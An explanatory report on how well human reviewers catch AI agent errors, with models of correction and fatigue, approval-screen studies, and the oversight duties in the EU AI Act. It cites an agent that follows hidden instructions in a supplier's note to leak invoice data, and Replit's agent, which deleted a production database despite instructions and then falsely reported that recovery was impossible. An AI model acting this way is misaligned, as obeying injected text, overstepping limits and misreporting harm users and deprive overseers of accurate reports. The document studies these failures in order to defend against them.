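| 55% | 65% | 0% | 84% | 85% |
| 55% | 65% | 5% | 82% | 94% |
| 55% | 65% | 10% | 79% | Out of reach |
| 55% | 50% | 0% | 78% | Out of reach |
| 70% | 65% | 0% | 90% | 51% |

A false override rate of 10% is enough to put the target out of reach, so designers who ignore this rate can set a target that no amount of review will meet. When a target is above the ceiling, Azevedo advises against delegating the task in its present form. The designer needs a more accurate agent, a better way to correct it, or a smaller task that the agent can already do.

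### Corrected results hide the agent's own error rate

Accuracy after correction is a poor guide to how good the agent is, because correction can hide the agent's errors, which Azevedo calls masking. In a software workflow that the paper reconstructs, 62% of the work at one stage was right before correction and 90% afterwards.

The number of corrections is also a poor guide to how many errors remain. If a reviewer changes 4% of an agent's outputs, all of them rightly, the agent may be wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer may correct 80% of its errors, which leaves 1% of outputs wrong. But the agent may also be wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer may correct only 20% of its errors, which leaves 16% wrong.

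In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose giving an agent more freedom one skill at a time, once its correction rate is low and a person has authorised the change. The system automatically takes the freedom away if corrections become too frequent. Weber and Taneja recognise that a reviewer who stops reading makes the agent look ready for more freedom and also disables this safeguard, so they recommend periodic checks with seeded errors. They work for a company developing such a system, and their small trial measured the quality of its outputs, not whether these rules work.

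Seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer catches and repairs 30 of 50 seeded errors, so c is estimated at 60% (95% confidence interval about 46% to 72%). Over the same period, the reviewer corrects 90 real errors, and a second check confirms that all 90 were errors. The reviewed outputs then probably contained about 90 / 0.6 = 150 real errors, of which about 60 got through. The uncertainty in c alone means that the number that got through could be anywhere from about 35 to 105.

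The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely seeded errors resemble real ones. If seeding makes the reviewer more careful, a rate measured during a month of seeding may not last after it stops. With an agent, the system must also block any planted action that the reviewer approves, or the test could do damage.

### When review lowers accuracy

Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more outputs than it spoils, which means that (1 − a)c must be greater than af. Rearranged, the condition is:

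a < c / (c + f)

For example, the teaching experts objected to 44% of wrong scores (c = 0.44) and 10% of right ones (f = 0.10), which puts the break-even point at 0.44 / 0.54, or about 81%. Full review would raise a less accurate AI from 70% to 76%, but lower a more accurate one from 95% to 88%. These rates come from one small experiment in which objecting did not change the AI's output, so 81% is not a general limit. Reviewers who knew that errors were rare would probably also object less often, which would lower both c and f.

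The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. If leaving an error uncorrected does w times as much harm as making a correct output wrong, the break-even point becomes wc / (wc + f). With the same two rates, the point rises to about 98% when w is 10 and falls to 69% when w is 0.5. For most agent actions w is well above 1, because refusing a safe action usually causes a delay, while approving a harmful one can destroy data or lose money. It may be below 1 for an agent that shuts down a machine in an emergency, because wrongly refusing the shutdown is more dangerous than wrongly approving it.

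Including the cost of the reviewer's time gives a rule for choosing which actions to escalate to a person. Suppose an agent's actions are right 98% of the time, a review costs $5, and a wrong refusal costs $20. If the reviewer corrects 44% of errors (c = 0.44) and wrongly refuses 10% of correct actions (f = 0.10), each review costs $6.96 on average, including the wrong refusals, and has a 0.88% chance of correcting an error. The review pays for itself only if the error would have cost more than about $790. If c were half as high, that threshold would be about $1,580.

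A company with these costs should have someone review a $5,000 payment but not a $50 one. Small errors will then go through unseen, and an agent that repeats a $50 mistake a thousand times does $50,000 of damage. A limit on the agent's total daily spending would catch that pattern without anyone having to read each payment.

### Choosing the cases a person sees

A reviewer who checks a random sample spends much of their time on outputs that are already right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an agent's stated confidence to choose which cases go to a person. The researchers gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence percentage, and verdicts with confidence below a threshold counted as sent to human review.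 They set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if the researchers could be 95% confident that its accuracy, including review, was at least 76%.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to pass, Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6% of its cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were wrong. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence identified wrong verdicts, so a benchmark score is little help in predicting how much review a system will need.

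Sonnet 5's estimated accuracy with review was 85.6%. If it was equally accurate in both halves of the data, random review would have had to cover about three quarters of the cases to do as well. Using an agent's confidence to choose cases doesn't reduce the amount of review when the confidence values are too coarse. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and it could pass only by sending every case to a person.

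No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right verdict, so no system could get more than 90% of cases right, however good the agent was. To reach a target of 85%, every system needed more than 90% of its cases reviewed.

The assumed 90% is the share of cases that end with the right verdict, not the share of errors the reviewer corrects, because some verdicts were already right before review. For Sonnet 5, the published figures imply that about 46% of the verdicts sent to review were already right. If the reviewer made 10% of those wrong, the reviewer would also have to correct about 90% of the errors for 90% of the cases to end right.

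The two systems could have passed with less effective review. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that 67.7% of reviewed cases would have to end with the right result for Sonnet 5 to pass, and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If the false override rate stayed the same, the share of errors the reviewer corrects, c, would have to be about 0.49 for Sonnet 5 and 0.63 for GPT-5.4. A reviewer who corrected 44% of errors would fall short with either system. Chatrath and colleagues also note that the cases an agent is unsure about may be harder for people than the rest. Errors that an agent makes confidently never reach the reviewer.

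Reviewers may save more time if they also know where in a case to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a second check on decisions by caseworkers in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Some simulated reviewers searched the cases that a statistical model rated risky. Others also had an AI tool that flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that differed from the payslip. Review with risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review with both scores and flags.

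Human caseworkers made these errors, but both the flags and the reviewers were simulated. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a ten-minute search of one part of a case corrected its errors half the time, and that a five-minute check of a flag corrected a real error 80% of the time. Those assumptions favour the flags, although the flags kept their advantage under a wide range of other assumptions. Flags also cannot reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned.

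### A reviewer who tires

The calculations so far treat c as fixed, however many cases the reviewer sees. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose performance falls with each request. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model scored the risk of each action. Actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

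Turan assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that went through because they ran automatically or the reviewer missed them.

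| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that went through at that share | Dangerous actions that went through with full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Fatigue therefore made escalating everything less safe than escalating about two thirds. In a separate calculation, Turan ignored fatigue and counted an unnecessary request as 1 unit of harm and a missed action of the worst kind as 50. Escalating almost everything then caused the least total harm.

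The fatigue curve is an assumption, as Turan emphasises, not a measurement of how real reviewers tire. It ignores breaks and assumes a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. The 64% and 72% also depend on this set of actions and on how well the language model scored them, so they are not recommended settings.

The order of the requests matters as much as their number. In this model, a routine request does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest requests first, adding routine ones at the end would do no harm and might let the reviewer catch a few more dangerous actions. Someone who checks finished reports can often work in that order, but someone who approves an agent's actions one by one usually cannot, because the later requests aren't known yet. A designer can instead limit the number of requests per shift and make the agent wait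 once the limit is reached. This leaves the agent idle, but letting the remaining actions through automatically would give up the protection.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each correct 60% of errors would together correct 84% if their misses were independent, because both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But people who share training, a screen and misleading output tend to miss the same errors, as the pairs of students in the flight simulator probably did.

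The 1983 edition of Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook has formulas for such dependence. If p is the chance that one person misses an error, the chance that a second person misses it after the first has is (1 + 6p)/7 under moderate dependence and (1 + p)/2 under high dependence. The table applies these formulas to p = 0.4.

| Dependence between reviewers | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Errors the pair corrects |
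|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 84% |
| Moderate | 49% | 81% |
| High | 70% | 72% |
| Complete | 100% | 60% |

Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement, and the formulas were not fitted to reviews of AI output. Even assuming high dependence may be too optimistic when some errors can only be found with a particular test. If 30% of errors require that test and neither reviewer runs it, the pair can correct at most 70% of errors.

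A second reviewer can also turn more correct outputs into errors. If each reviewer has a false override rate of 10% and either may overrule the AI, the pair's rate is 19% when their mistakes are independent. The break-even accuracy then falls from 86% for one reviewer to 82% for two. Requiring both to agree before overruling the AI would cut the false override rate to 1%, but the pair would correct only 36% of errors.

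A second reviewer may be more useful checking different outputs. If an organisation has time for only 500 reviews of 1,000 outputs, and each review corrects 60% of the errors present, checking 500 outputs once corrects 30% of all errors. Checking 250 outputs twice corrects 21%, even if the two reviewers miss errors independently. Double review makes more sense once every important output has been reviewed once, or for a few actions with very serious consequences.

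### Checks that fail differently from people

An automatic check helps more than a second reviewer would if it catches errors that people tend to miss. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that are hard to see in a single approval request. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

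The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's rule and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
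| Same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People refused more legitimate requests with the fuller screens, but they also became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Their sensitivity, calculated from the table, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the consequence screen. Unsafe requests would be far rarer in ordinary use, and the volunteers were not professional reviewers.

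Hossain and colleagues then tested a program that tracks which data went into each file and blocks an action when the result would break the user's rule. It also blocks actions whose history it cannot establish. In tests with planted attacks and no human reviewer, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 43.3% of runs without the program and 5.0% with it. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the program and 104 without it. When the program had only partial records of the agent's activity, it blocked much more legitimate work.

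Such a program doesn't get tired, and a twelfth step takes little more work than the first. But if the approval screen relies on the program, the reviewer can miss the same errors it does. If the program fails to record a link between two files, for example, the summary will omit that link too. The reviewer needs some evidence that does not come through the program, such as the file itself, so that the review is a separate check.

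### Limiting what a missed error can do

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from errors that every check has missed. An agent without permission to change a company's main database cannot delete it, even if its overseer approves the attempt. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats permissions and separate working environments as the first line of defence, with human supervision for the risks that remain. The paper cites Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes.

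Security engineers call this approach least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. But the agent then cannot do legitimate work outside those limits unless someone grants an exception. If requests for exceptions become frequent, people approve those without reading them too.

Reversible actions give the overseer a second chance to correct errors. If a reviewer corrects 60% of errors before they take effect, someone notices half of the rest within a day, and undoing those works 90% of the time, the share corrected rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 78%. Backups and old versions of files make it possible to undo changes, but they require storage and maintenance. A company can also hold outgoing payments or emails for an hour, though this delays every legitimate one. These measures don't help with an error that nobody notices while it can still be stopped or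 undone, or with a secret that has already leaked.

The overseer also has to know that an action can be undone. After deleting the database, the Replit agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Recovery instructions should therefore come from a source other than the agent.

### When to take back control

An overseer who finds an error in an agent's work must decide whether to correct it and let the agent continue, or take over for a while. Yan and colleagues model this decision by assuming that errors come in clusters. For example, an agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may then mislead it again.

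They represent this with a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of another. A simple version with invented numbers shows why early checking can be valuable. If each incident causes 0.8 further incidents on average, one initial error leads to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 incidents in total. If closer checking halves the figure to 0.4, the total falls to about 1.7.

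Records of real agents provide some evidence that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues found that predictions improved when they used the history of earlier incidents, both in coding sessions and in a set of benchmark runs. The evidence is exploratory, since the coding test contained only 52 incidents and the labels were provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error caused the next, because a hard task can produce several errors on its own.

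In one simulation, a controller chooses between letting the AI operate autonomously and having a person direct the work with AI help. Using the person costs more, but their checking makes incidents less likely to cause others. The controller learned to hand over to the person after a cluster of incidents and to return control to the AI as the incidents' influence faded. This scored better on a combined measure of quality, risk and cost than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout.

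In the simulation, how long the person should stay in charge depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began with the AI in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time when incidents had half their standard influence on later ones, 46% at the standard level, and 74% at 1.5 times that level. When the person's fixed cost rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value, the share fell from 76% to 14%. A company that copied a threshold from the simulation without measuring its own costs and incidents could therefore supervise far too much or far too little.

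Handing over control itself burdens the person, who has to work out what the agent has been doing. The model includes a penalty for each switch, and a higher penalty made the controller switch less often. Handovers in the model happen after a random delay, so it does not describe an emergency stop, which has to work immediately.

For an imperfect reviewer, the most important assumption is that the controller sees every relevant incident as soon as it happens. The programmers who missed most of the silent defects in their agent's code would have had little reason to take over. Yan and colleagues expect delayed detection to let incidents accumulate before a takeover, which may make steady supervision safer than waiting for a warning.

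## What do laws that require human oversight assume the overseer can do?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, as Laux and Ruschemeier report in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The Act's main articles on oversight mostly list what an overseer must be able to do. They don't set a minimum share of a system's mistakes that reviewers must correct, though a company can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers correct.

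### The duties in Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 places duties on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, and Article 26 places them on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The table sorts the main duties in the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* by whether they call for a power, a competence or a result.

| Provision | Duty | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
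| 14(1) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | A result, with no measure |
| 14(2) | Aim oversight at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | An aim |
| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it | Competence |
| 14(4)(b) | Enable them to remain aware of automation bias | Competence |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable them to interpret the output correctly | Competence |
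| 14(4)(d) | Enable them to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system | Power |
| 14(4)(e) | Enable them to stop the system safely | Power |
| 26(2) | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Competence and power |
| 26(5) | Monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk | Action by the deployer |

The only duty that concerns a result is the duty to make effective oversight possible. Sterz and colleagues match the five abilities in Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act to three of their four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, self-control and epistemic access. None of the five abilities requires the fourth condition, fitting intentions, so an overseer who approves everything to clear the queue could have all five.

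The monitoring duty relates most closely to the correction probability, c, because it includes detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". But an ordinary error may be none of these. If the provider states in its documents that a system is 95% accurate, one wrong output in 20 is expected performance.

Article 14(5) adds a procedure for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either of them can therefore block a false match, although a strong resemblance may mislead both. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

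None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them in July 2026, days before the general starting date of 2 August 2026 given in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

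### Every power and competence, but few corrections

Suppose an overseer knows that a system is wrong 5% of the time, has learned about automation bias, understands what each output means and can override or stop the system. With the sensitivity of 2 assumed in the earlier calculations, an overseer using the best threshold would still catch only 32% of the errors if a miss were as bad as a false alarm, or 75% if a miss were ten times as bad.

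This overseer has every power and competence listed in Article 14(4) and isn't biased towards the machine, so a warning about bias wouldn't help.

Being aware of a bias only partly protects people from it. Student flight crews who had learned about automation errors still followed many of an automated aid's false instructions.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) makes effectiveness the legal standard, so providers must take measures that actually reduce automation bias. On this reading, low correction rates would not satisfy the law. They see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the awareness duty by just adding a notice to the instructions. They also argue that deployers share the duty to reduce this bias, because deployers control workload, training and working conditions, which all affect how much people rely on a machine.

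That interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't specify how effective oversight has to be, and it is hard to enforce. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, since an unbiased overseer might have made the same mistake. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

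People also sometimes disagree about which outputs are wrong. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider of a hiring system counts a selection as fair if the selection rate for each sex is at least 80% of the rate for the other. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer may still judge it fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold. An overseer's c has no definite value until someone decides whether approving the selection was an error.

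The awareness duty could also raise the false override rate, f. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, so providers may design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many recommendations. The unnecessary rejections would harm the deployer, and some people would be denied a loan or a job that the system had rightly recommended.

### Checklists, tests and draft standards

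*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor can use a checklist to ask whether overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether a stop button exists. Alternatively, researchers can observe overseers at work and measure how often they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

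A checklist takes little effort, but the overseer who catches 32% of errors would pass it. Testing requires expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace or a new version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing when the checklist result is unclear. That would still miss cases in which the result is clear but misleading.

A basic test can be practical to run. If reviewers correct 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for c is about 71% to 87%. A regulator could accept that as evidence that c was above 70% for errors of that kind during the test. Making the errors realistic and repeating the test after the system or the staff change would probably take more work than counting the corrections.

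Technical standards may eventually settle how providers show compliance. A draft European standard on human oversight, listed in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Both clauses fit on one page with the start of another, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it set 7 October 2026 as the end of public consultation.

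CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure for AI standards. If a draft passes consultation and skips the formal vote, the European standards bodies leave the comments for the next version. If they use that procedure here, a weakness in the testing clause could remain in the first published standard.

### Can a penalty clause prove that oversight is real?

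A client who cannot see how well a provider's staff catch errors might ask for a financial guarantee. Bauer models a provider that promises to pay if its human backup fails. The promise is evidence of real backup only if a provider without it could not afford to make the promise.

The payment also has to make up for failures that the client cannot prove. If the client can prove half of them, a payment of twice the loss is needed to compensate the client on average. Proof becomes harder when the tool that checks the work uses the same underlying AI model as the tool that produced it, because both may miss the same errors. If that lowers the chance of proof to 40%, the payment must be 2.5 times the loss. (These percentages are invented.)

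Courts may refuse to enforce such a payment. In English law since 2015, a penalty is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that courts might recognise an interest in keeping human experts capable of stepping in. But in the model, that interest exists only if clients can already tell real backup from a pretence, which requires large enforceable penalties.

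Bauer derives that a regime in which courts enforce only compensation always sustains itself, and that a more permissive regime can too under some conditions. With the values chosen for England, the market moves towards the permissive regime if its participants expect courts to enforce more than about 1.77 times the loss, and towards compensation if they expect less. If insurers withdraw for long enough, providers can no longer afford large promises and the permissive regime may collapse, in which case restoring the insurance does not bring the regime back.

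Bauer calibrated these values instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest on which the model depends. A computer check of part of the proof supports its logic but not its assumptions. The model also takes the human's chance of rescuing a failed case as given, so it addresses whether a promise of good oversight is credible but gives no evidence that overseers correct many errors.

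### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

Ben Green, an influential critic of these requirements, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), written while the AI Act was still a proposal. He argued that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. He claimed that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials and the public believe that a human will prevent the harm, and that agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the algorithm itself.

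Requiring human oversight could correct some of an AI system's errors and still leave people worse off. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits agency make the wrong decision 4% of the time, and an AI system would be wrong 10% of the time. The agency would normally reject the system, but it adopts it on the assumption that reviewers will correct 80% of the errors, leaving only 2% of decisions wrong. If the reviewers actually correct 30% of the errors and never change a right decision to a wrong one, 7% of decisions end up wrong. That is better than the AI system would do without review, but worse than the 4% error rate the agency would have kept if it had not overestimated its reviewers.

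The argument depends on agencies overestimating c, and an example can't show how often they do. The argument also doesn't imply that governments should drop human review from systems they already use. In the example, removing the reviewers would raise the error rate from 7% to 10%.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and provide empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review this justification and obtain democratic approval. In the example, a trial with deliberately inserted errors would have revealed the gap between 80% and 30% before any claimant received a wrong decision. The proposal would also slow the adoption of good systems, and small agencies might struggle to run a convincing trial.

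### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it instead of the human.

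*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It first warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to react. Criminal liability fell on the driver, not Uber.

The driver's job was to watch the road without waiting for a warning, so the late warning does not excuse her. But Uber had designed a job that required her to hover her hands over the wheel and do nothing, in this case for 19 minutes before the crash. Elish's argument is strongest as a claim about how people divide the blame, and it can hold even if the operator is at fault.

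Chiodo and colleagues propose that responsibility should reflect the human's actual role. They describe the AI system as a program that can query a person, and distinguish three arrangements by how the answers can affect the result. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the program finish or stop it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, the program makes one meaningful query at the end and outputs the answer, as when the driver chooses from several routes. In involved interaction, the program makes several meaningful queries along the way, as when the driver works out the journey with the planner step by step.

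Chiodo and colleagues argue that the legal terms "effective" and "meaningful" rule out trivial monitoring, and that the law should favour involved interaction. Each question in that interaction reveals something about what the program is doing, so the process becomes easier to explain, but it also becomes harder to determine whose contribution caused a bad result. They call this trade-off unavoidable, although they argue for it informally and do not prove it.

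Chiodo and colleagues' classification describes how a person can influence the result, not how well the person uses that influence. The programmers who worked with a coding agent were closely involved in this sense, yet they missed most of the silent defects. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement.

When the cause of harm is unclear, they suggest that courts could borrow from British asbestos cases. Some workers had breathed asbestos at several companies and couldn't prove which exposure made them ill, so the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, may also shift some of the burden to producers. According to Bauer, it allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively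 difficult, unless the producer shows otherwise.

### Reasons for human review besides accuracy

A law might require human oversight for reasons that don't depend only on c. One is contestability, the ability of the person affected to challenge a decision. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Accuracy still matters, because an appeal that never reversed a wrong decision would be worthless. But a reviewer who missed an error in the original file may correct it once the applicant points to a missing payslip, so a low c in routine review doesn't show that appeals fail.

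Another reason to require human oversight is dignity. Someone who loses a benefit or custody of a child may reasonably want a person to have considered the case, even if a machine would have reached the same decision. A reviewer can meet that need without correcting any errors, for example by listening to the person and explaining a correct decision, but not by signing without reading the case.

Accountability is the third reason to involve people. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats the human capacity for moral responsibility as a reason separate from people's ability to understand situations that machines cannot. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues more practically that a person who would bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it. Elish's argument limits how far accountability justifies a human reviewer.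 Punishing an overseer who had 0.2 seconds to respond to a warning gives the company little reason to provide an earlier one. Holding the company responsible gives it that reason without requiring a person to approve each output.
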